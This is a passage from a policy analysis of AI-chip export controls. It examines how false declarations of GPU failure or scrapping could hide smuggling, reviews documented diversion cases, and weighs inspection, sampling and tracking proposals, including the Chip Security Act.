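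Other owners strip broken hardware for parts. A GPU sits on a circuit board with many cheaper components, and if one of them fails, the whole board may stop working even though the processor is fine. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found independent repair shops in China salvaging valuable silicon from the failed boards of banned GPUs. An owner could therefore truthfully report a board as failed and sell it as scrap, and its processor could end up running in a country that isn't allowed to buy it.

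Resale is a transfer, not a loss, so the chip should leave the seller's books and enter the buyer's. The two sets of records can then be compared, but only if the buyer is required to keep records.

Recycling can turn chips back into bulk material. A recycler that buys old boards by weight may record 500 kg of electronics and no serial numbers. After the boards are shredded, it is hard to tell how many GPUs were among them. An owner could send 900 GPUs, plus worthless boards weighing about as much as another 100, and claim to have sent 1,000.

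Thieves may also steal chips in transit. The owner's report of the theft is true, but the chips still work and someone else has them, so the theft is as worrying for export control as a false report that chips were scrapped.

A fire can destroy thousands of chips in one night, along with the evidence of how many were there. If the owner calculates the loss by subtracting the surviving chips from the last inventory, the total includes any chips that left the building between that inventory and the fire. Staff at a uranium plant can similarly attribute a missing kilogram to a fire. Smoke and water may ruin some chips and leave others usable, so the owner has to test them or write them all off.

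### What the published failure rates count

A large training job needs thousands of GPUs to work in step, and one fault can stop them all. Companies therefore track interruptions, which are not the same as dead chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and the GPUs' high-speed memory was the most common cause.

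New equipment can be much less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system of more than 1,600 recently introduced AI accelerators (a broader term for chips of this kind) that averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. Operators can also greatly reduce the failure rate. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that staff cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster with thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a monthly hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% at IBM, where many of the failures required repair by the vendor.

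The last column of the table gives each figure as a yearly rate. The BlueLM and IBM rates are probably for servers, which usually hold several GPUs each.

| Source | What it counts | Reported rate | Per 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | Training interruptions | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 84 |
| *SIGMA* | System disruptions | 5.52 per day, over 1,600 accelerators | about 125 |
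| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | Hardware failures | 0.1% per day, down from 2% | 37, down from 730 |
| *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures at IBM | 2–5% per month | 24–60 |
| BNN Bloomberg | GPUs needing repair | One repair after 2–5 years | 20–50 |

An inspector would want to know the share of chips that fail permanently in a year, but none of these figures measures it. A rate of 730 failures per 100 machines must count the same machines many times.

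In the Meta data, faults in the GPUs' memory, computing circuits and temperature parts caused 214 of the 678 interruptions, or 32%. That is roughly 0.27 interruptions per server per year, or 3.3 per 100 GPUs if each server holds eight, as is usual for this generation.

If many of the GPUs counted in the 3.3% recovered, the share that died must be lower. Applying the proportion that ByteDance fixed by restarting reduces the figure to 2.6%, and applying the proportion from the 256-GPU study reduces it to 0.9%. Some of the GPUs in that 0.9% would need only a reset or a repair. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out GPU faults that Meta's engineers recorded as connection problems and chips that failed a test before the job began. A share anywhere from under 1% to somewhat over 3% seems possible, and that range is for one company's well-run machines.

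Rates also change with the hardware. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which explains most of the difference. Rates also don't always rise in proportion to the number of chips. Meta's rate on 32,000 GPUs implies an interruption about every 50 minutes on 100,000, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval for 100,000 at 18 minutes, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes an estimate of 30 minutes.

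Some faults are hard even for an honest owner to demonstrate. In silent data corruption, a chip occasionally produces a wrong answer without any error message. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical problems to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case the only symptom was that 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta had earlier attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. It adds that heavy training can expose defects that would probably pass a manufacturer's stress tests. An owner may thus have good reason to scrap a chip that switches on and passes a quick check, but a dishonest owner could give the same reason for scrapping a healthy one.

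### An owner who declares 4,000 losses

Suppose that inspectors expect 3% of chips to be lost in a year, and that an owner of 100,000 chips declares 4,000 losses instead of 3,000. If each chip fails independently, the number of losses varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) = 54

The declared losses exceed the expected number by 1,000, or more than 18 standard deviations, so chance can't explain the excess. Either this owner's chips fail at a rate above 3% a year or the declaration is false.

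But if the 3% rate could easily be wrong by a percentage point, the expected number of losses could be wrong by 1,000. Together, the two uncertainties give a standard deviation of about 1,001. Losses of 4,000 would then be only one standard deviation above the expected figure, which is unremarkable.

The next table shows how much depends on this uncertainty. The alarm threshold allows false alarms in 5% of cases.

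| Uncertainty in the failure rate | Standard deviation | How far 4,000 stands out | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 18.5 | 3,089 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 114 | 8.8 | 3,187 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 503 | 2.0 | 3,827 |
| 1 percentage point | 1,001 | 1.0 | 4,647 |

In the last row, an owner who really loses 3,000 chips could sell another 1,600 and stay below the threshold. If the owner sold 1,000, inspectors would have a 26% chance of raising an alarm, allowing for uncertainty about the true rate. The chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in one annual balance at the pilot reprocessing plant is the same.

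An error in the assumed failure rate is a bias, like that of a scale that reads high. An error of one percentage point exceeds the random spread in the number of failures once an owner has more than about 290 chips. For any owner with thousands of chips, as for a large uranium plant, such a bias is therefore a larger source of error than random variation.

Tracking losses for longer doesn't help much either. If the owner replaces losses and keeps 100,000 chips running for five years, inspectors who assume a 3% annual failure rate should expect 15,000 losses, with a random spread of about 120. If the assumed rate is off by one percentage point, their estimate will be off by 5,000. They therefore couldn't distinguish a steady sale of 1,000 chips a year from extra failures caused by poor cooling.

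Inspectors could try to estimate the normal loss rate from other owners' figures, but those would be self-reported too. If several large owners overstated their losses, the average would rise and each of them would look normal. A nuclear plant has the same problem when it calibrates its instruments against an inaccurate reference standard.

Real chips don't fail independently, which makes the problem a little worse. If the staff always scrap whole servers of eight, the random spread rises from 54 to about 150. A bad production batch or a burst cooling pipe could cause 1,000 genuine extra losses at once, but the owner should be able to name the batch or the date. A specific batch or date is easier to investigate than a loss rate that is slightly high everywhere.

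### Smugglers and dummy servers

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a March 2026 indictment in the largest known diversion case. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer; a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

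The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas.

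Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the manager is still at large, so the charges against them remain unproven. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, is not a defendant.

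The auditors may have counted the boxes correctly, but counting can't distinguish a dummy with the right label from a real item. An inspector who counts fuel rods without checking the seals could also accept dummies as real.

Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026 over servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that another 56 never left Taiwan. Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites to get around the controls. Company staff were supposed to visit any customer who ordered more than eight such servers. Eight servers, the most a customer could order without a visit, went through a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan, though the number may be a coincidence.

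Other cases involve fake buyers, false labels and roundabout routes:

- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was a real estate firm that had never completed a property deal, EconoTimes reports.
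- A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in an investigation that seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Houston prosecutors also allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist.
- Three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.
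- Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, as Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports.
- Malaysian officials intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that someone had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

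### The repair trade in China

Smuggled chips eventually break, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace them in China. By mid-2025 about a dozen small companies there were repairing them. One told BNN Bloomberg that it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. Another could handle 200 chips a month. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China, though the owners didn't want their names published.

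Nvidia's spokesperson called it a "nonstarter, both technically and economically" to use restricted chips without official support. The amount of repair work suggests otherwise.

It is tempting to work backward from the repairs to the number of banned chips in China, but the failure rate gets in the way again. At full capacity the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year. If half of all chips need repair each year, that would be the work from about 17,000 chips, and if 3% do, from 280,000. (Some of the A100s may also have arrived legally, before the ban.)

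The trade creates a market for broken chips, so an owner elsewhere who declares a dead GPU as a loss may find a buyer who can repair it for about a tenth of its original price.

### Has anyone falsely claimed a loss?

As prosecutors and reporters describe these cases, none involved a false claim that chips had failed, been scrapped or been lost. The smugglers falsified other parts of the account.

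| Part of the account | False statement | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | The buyer will use the chips itself | The company in Southeast Asia |
| Shipments | The boxes contain something else | The "electric components" in Malaysia |
| Physical inventory | The servers are still here | The dummy servers |
| Declared losses | The chips failed or were scrapped | None in these cases |

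One reason may be that claiming losses is a poor way to hide smuggling on this scale. At eight GPUs each, 2,107 servers contain almost 17,000 chips, and no buyer could plausibly report all of them broken, especially when the servers were supposed to be unused in a warehouse. An owner of 100,000 chips who hid 1,000 a year among the failures would need 17 years to hide that many.

Investigators would also be less likely to discover a false loss claim than dummy servers, which take up a warehouse, or a mislabeled shipment, which can be opened at the border. A false scrapping report leaves one wrong entry in a ledger, in a category where everyone expects thousands. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has made such a claim.

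Smugglers staged the dummies because auditors had started to visit. If owners had to account for every chip every year, a small-scale smuggler might well file false loss reports instead, since they cost almost nothing. In 2025 traders in China were asking more than 3 million yuan, or about $420,000, for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At that price, 1,000 chips falsely reported as failed alongside 3,000 real failures would be worth more than $50 million.

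## How a declared chip loss could be checked

Falsely reporting that chips have failed is easy only if nobody asks to see them. Inspectors could pick a few declared losses at random and ask for the remains, without needing to know the normal failure rate. Unlike buried or diluted uranium waste, a dead GPU is a solid object with a serial number, so an owner who has really scrapped one can keep it for inspection.

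### From a dead chip to a bare statement

The table lists the evidence an owner could offer for a loss, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | How a dishonest owner could fake it | Cost to an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Dead chip with a readable identifier | Put the missing chip's number on another dead chip | Storage until inspectors have drawn their sample |
| Destruction watched by an inspector | Substitute replicas or bribe the inspector | Waiting for the visit, and any resale value |
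| Maker's return record | Send back a different chip or bribe the maker's staff | Shipping, often in exchange for a free replacement |
| Recycler's certificate | Use a recycler that resells chips or exists only on paper | A small fee, or less money for the scrap |
| Owner's statement | Write a false one | Almost nothing |

A dead chip is the best evidence because a second inspector can examine it if the first was careless or corrupt. Its identifier must be hard to move, because smugglers have already used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. A number engraved on the chip's package is better than a sticker, and one stored electronically inside the chip is better still. However, nobody can read the electronic number if the chip won't power up. Inspectors would also need the maker's records to check that the number matches the model and batch.

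A forger could buy broken chips and renumber them. This would require one broken chip of the right model for every working chip sold, but the expense might be worthwhile when a working chip sells for about $50,000 in China. Inspectors can make the scheme more expensive by crushing each chip after examining it, so that nobody can present it twice or send it to a repair shop.

An inspector who watches a chip being shredded can confirm that it no longer exists, whether or not it had failed. That is enough for export control, because a shredded chip can't be smuggled. But nobody can examine the chip again afterward, so the inspector has to compare its identifiers with the declaration before it is shredded.

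A return record is useful because the maker wrote it, and the maker has its own reason to test a chip before replacing it. Return records are less useful for chips more than three years old, which are normally out of warranty. A recycler's certificate is weaker evidence because the owner chooses and pays the recycler, and the certificate may give only a weight. If it had to list serial numbers and inspectors could visit the recycler, the certificate would be much stronger evidence.

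Even a declaration of loss without supporting evidence has some value if the owner has to identify each chip. If a listed chip is later found working in another country, investigators know whose records to check, though someone may have taken it from the scrap without the owner's knowledge.

### Ten requests for remains

Suppose that a share f of an owner's declared losses is false, and that inspectors ask for the remains of n chips chosen at random. The owner escapes only if every request happens to land on a genuine loss, so

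chance of exposing at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If an owner declares 4,000 losses and 1,000 of them were secret sales, f is 0.25. Ten requests then have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of exposing at least one false entry. Comparing the same owner's loss rate with an uncertain industry norm had only a 26% chance of raising an alarm.

| Share of entries that are false | 10 requests | 30 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
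|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

For a long list, the number of requests needed to expose fraud depends on the share of false entries and very little on the list's length. This makes large owners easy to check, but it also lets them hide a small share of false entries among many real ones. An owner who adds 100 false entries to a list of 4,000 has only a 22% chance of being exposed by ten requests, and could sell the chips for about $5 million. The penalty would have to exceed roughly $23 million for the fraud to lose money on average.

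The 94% chance of exposure depends on three conditions. The owner must submit the list of serial numbers before the inspectors choose which chips to check, just as a nuclear operator commits to its figures before inspectors pick containers. The remains must still exist when the inspectors ask for them, so the owner can't shred any until the inspectors have drawn the sample. The inspectors must also be able to spot forgeries. If half the fakes pass, the chance of exposure falls to 74%.

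An honest owner may also lose some dead chips. If 2% of them are missing, ten requests will turn up at least one missing chip 18% of the time. Inspectors could instead ask for 20 chips and treat three or more missing chips as grounds for a full investigation. This honest owner would trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, while the owner with 1,000 false entries would trigger one 91% of the time.

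### Fires, thefts and lost shipments

Inspectors can't examine a chip that was stolen from a warehouse or vanished from a truck. In a chip inventory, these losses are the equivalent of MUF, because the owner can offer an explanation but can't produce the chip. Once inspectors start asking for scrapped chips, a dishonest owner also has an incentive to falsely report thefts instead.

Fires usually leave more evidence than thefts. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, which is hotter than most building fires, so investigators might be able to count processors in the debris even if the serial numbers have burned off. They would also need a count from shortly before the fire and a record of everything that left the building after that count. If chips are lost in transit, investigators can compare the records of the sender, the carrier and the recipient. A claim of theft often rests on the owner's word,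 although making a false report to the police and an insurer is a crime, and an insurance claim gives the insurer a reason to investigate.

Regulators could cap the losses an owner may declare without producing remains. With a cap of 0.1% a year, an owner of 100,000 chips could write off 100 a year this way before facing an investigation. But owners could come to treat the cap as an allowance. If owners of ten million chips all used the full 0.1%, 10,000 chips a year would disappear without anyone having to explain them, enough for two of the 5,000-chip groups that worry Scher and Thiergart. One bad fire could also push an honest owner far over the cap.

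Another option is to count missing chips against a country's allowance. Suppose a treaty lets a country hold 100,000 chips, and it reports 500 stolen. Inspectors would keep counting those 500 toward its total, so it could hold only 99,500 others. The country would gain nothing by hiding 500 chips and importing 500 replacements. The rule would do much less to deter a smuggler who has already been paid for the chips, and a real victim of theft would lose part of its allowance as well as the chips. Ending the deduction after some years, when the chips are obsolete, would reduce the harm to victims.

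Either rule gives owners a motive to hide losses by leaving missing chips on the books. It would therefore need to be combined with regular counts and much harsher penalties for hiding a loss than for reporting one.

### Treaty proposals

In a 2023 appendix on chip accounting, Baker considers a country that diverts chips from an "elimination facility", where owners destroy old hardware, by falsely reporting that it has melted them. Baker describes the accounting design to show that such accounting is possible, not to recommend it.

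Under this design, countries would register every cutting-edge AI chip with an international organization, giving its identifier and location. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites, elimination facilities or, for a limited time, in transit. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the matching chips. Sites would have to hold each chip for a minimum period, so that they couldn't always claim they had just shipped the one the inspectors asked for.

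Those visits can't catch a false report of destruction, because a chip reported as melted is no longer on the list of chips to check. Baker therefore adds inspectors and unattended cameras at the elimination facilities. The alternative is a compulsory storage period before destruction, long enough for the chips to become useless or obsolete. Storage is simpler, but it might have to last many years. Chinese shops were still repairing A100s in 2025, almost three years after the United States banned their export to China.

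*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. Parties to the treaty could destroy chips only under oversight.

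Sampling would not be enough for such a treaty because of the limit of 16. If an owner hid 17 false entries among 3,000 genuine losses, inspectors would need to ask for the remains from about 500 entries to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Supervising all destruction would be more reliable, though the treaty would still need a rule for thefts and fires.

Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification methods concentrates on tracking declared chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centers now, but chips that attest to their own location would need better protection against tampering. One proposed device is an enclosure that destroys the chip inside if anyone tampers with it. That would create a new kind of declared loss, and inspectors would want to see the remains to check whether the device had gone off.

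### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that advanced chips have not been diverted to countries such as China. Its reporting rule differs between versions.

| Version | Duty to report |
|---|---|
| Original bill, 2025 | Exporters must promptly report credible information that a chip is not where it should be |
| House committee, March 2026 | The final rule includes a duty to report when a security mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
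| Defense bill amendment, June 2026 | The final rule may include such a duty |

The original wording, in the text from the House Select Committee on China, depends on what the exporter happens to learn. The March version would come closer to a rule on declared losses. A dead chip can't respond to an electronic location check, so each failure could require a report after the owner had a reasonable time to fix the problem. The June text makes this optional.

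That text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would accept several security mechanisms, including periodic audits, electronic location checks and attestations from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. A company headquartered in the United States would have to certify that it keeps secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The amendment doesn't mention disposal anywhere else, and it doesn't require the company to keep dead chips or let anyone watch their destruction, so an attestation could rest on the company's own scrap records.

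Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the March version for calling the audits "periodic" instead of requiring random or short-notice visits. An owner who knows the date could borrow working chips for the day to make up the count. Advance notice is less useful for faking scrap if inspectors choose the serial numbers after the owner has submitted the list, because borrowing the right dead chip is much harder. Rehman also objects that the bill permits but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The June amendment also leaves this optional. Without such a record, an inspector has no independent list to compare with an owner's declared losses.

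The act now has a good chance of becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Faisal describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

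### When a chip stops answering

Location tracking has already begun without the law requiring it. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (young companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and locates them using server data and signal delays. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

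A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message and gets the chip's reply one millisecond later, the chip is within 100 km. Delays on the line only make the chip seem farther away, so it is hard to make a distant chip seem near. The main weakness is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracts the key can answer from another computer in the right place.

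Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not a data center from a warehouse across the road. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

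Remote checks are less useful for declared losses, because a broken chip stops responding, and so does a working chip that a smuggler has unplugged or is running offline. Data from before the chip stopped responding could help. If its memory errors had been increasing for weeks, a failure is believable. If 200 healthy chips in one building stopped responding on the same afternoon and the owner reported 200 unrelated failures, inspectors would know to ask for the remains of those chips. If a chip on the scrap list responds again from any location, it was not destroyed.

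### Which nuclear lessons apply

Independent records matter as much for chips as for uranium, because an owner who controls both the inventory and the scrap list can make the two match. Inspectors therefore need records from the maker, the carrier and the recycler. The owner could still collude with these companies, but faking a loss would then require more people.

Owners should also record losses promptly. NUMEC apparently covered one customer's loss with another customer's material. A chip owner can't easily do the same, because each chip has a serial number. But an owner could sell a chip in January, keep it on the books, and declare it failed in December, when the camera footage from January may be gone. A deadline of perhaps 30 days for reporting a loss would force the owner to identify the chip while someone can still check the footage and the error logs.

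A fine or an insurance payment should not close the case of a missing chip, because the chip may still be running somewhere. NUMEC paid for its missing uranium, but nobody found out where it had gone. The chip's serial number should stay on a list of missing chips that makers and repairers have to consult.

Other parts of nuclear accounting don't apply to chips. Chip owners don't need the allowance for measurement error that a uranium plant does, and chips have no equivalent of holdup, except for the occasional one forgotten in a storeroom. Inspectors could eventually drop a missing chip from the list because chips become obsolete, but they could never do this with stolen uranium. An owner can also destroy a chip permanently, whereas a plant can't destroy uranium-235 by shredding or burning it.

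### Cost, secrecy and chips already sold

Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting chips would cause little disruption. The calculation uses the same formula as the requests for remains, solved for the number of chips to inspect. With 2.5 billion chips worldwide, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation involving 100,000 chips, or 580,000 a year for one involving 10,000. Even if each examination took 100 chips out of use for a day, Baker estimates that the interruption would be 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for IAEA inspections.

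Checking scrap should cost less, because examining a dead chip doesn't interrupt any work. If inspectors requested 30 chips a year from each of 1,000 owners, they would examine 30,000 chips a year. Owners would have to store their dead chips and could not sell them for parts during that time. A company that had 100,000 chips and lost 4,000 a year would be storing as many GPUs as 500 servers hold, which would be a nuisance but not a serious expense.

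The industry has mainly objected to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

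Secrecy is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that companies would sell the same chips to the US government and its allies. An attacker who broke the tracking mechanism might learn where sensitive systems are, or disable them. Huizenga's amendment partly addresses this by exempting chips inside the United States and ruling out any requirement for kill switches. The exemption is less reassuring if chips sold domestically contain the same software.

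Asking for the remains of failed chips avoids that risk, since a failed chip needs no tracking software. Handing over the remains also reveals little about the owner's work, because a GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the owner can remove the server's storage drives first. The list of losses does reveal roughly how many chips an owner has and how often they fail. In the context of treaties, Baker points out that nearly all countries have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, which can be as sensitive as those of data centers.

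Chips already sold are the hardest to bring into any system of checks. The security requirements in Huizenga's amendment would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that stays with its present foreign owner might never need a security mechanism. The amendment lets the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of chips exported earlier, but bars it from requiring location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. Checks on older chips would therefore depend on software updates, which an owner with something to hide can refuse to install.

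Inspectors would also need an opening inventory. They could start from the makers' sales records and ask each buyer to show the chips or say what became of them. Some buyers would say that chips had failed years earlier and gone to a recycler. Many of those claims would be true, but the buyers would have had no reason to keep the remains as proof. Inspectors would have to accept the claims or begin with a large number of chips listed as missing.
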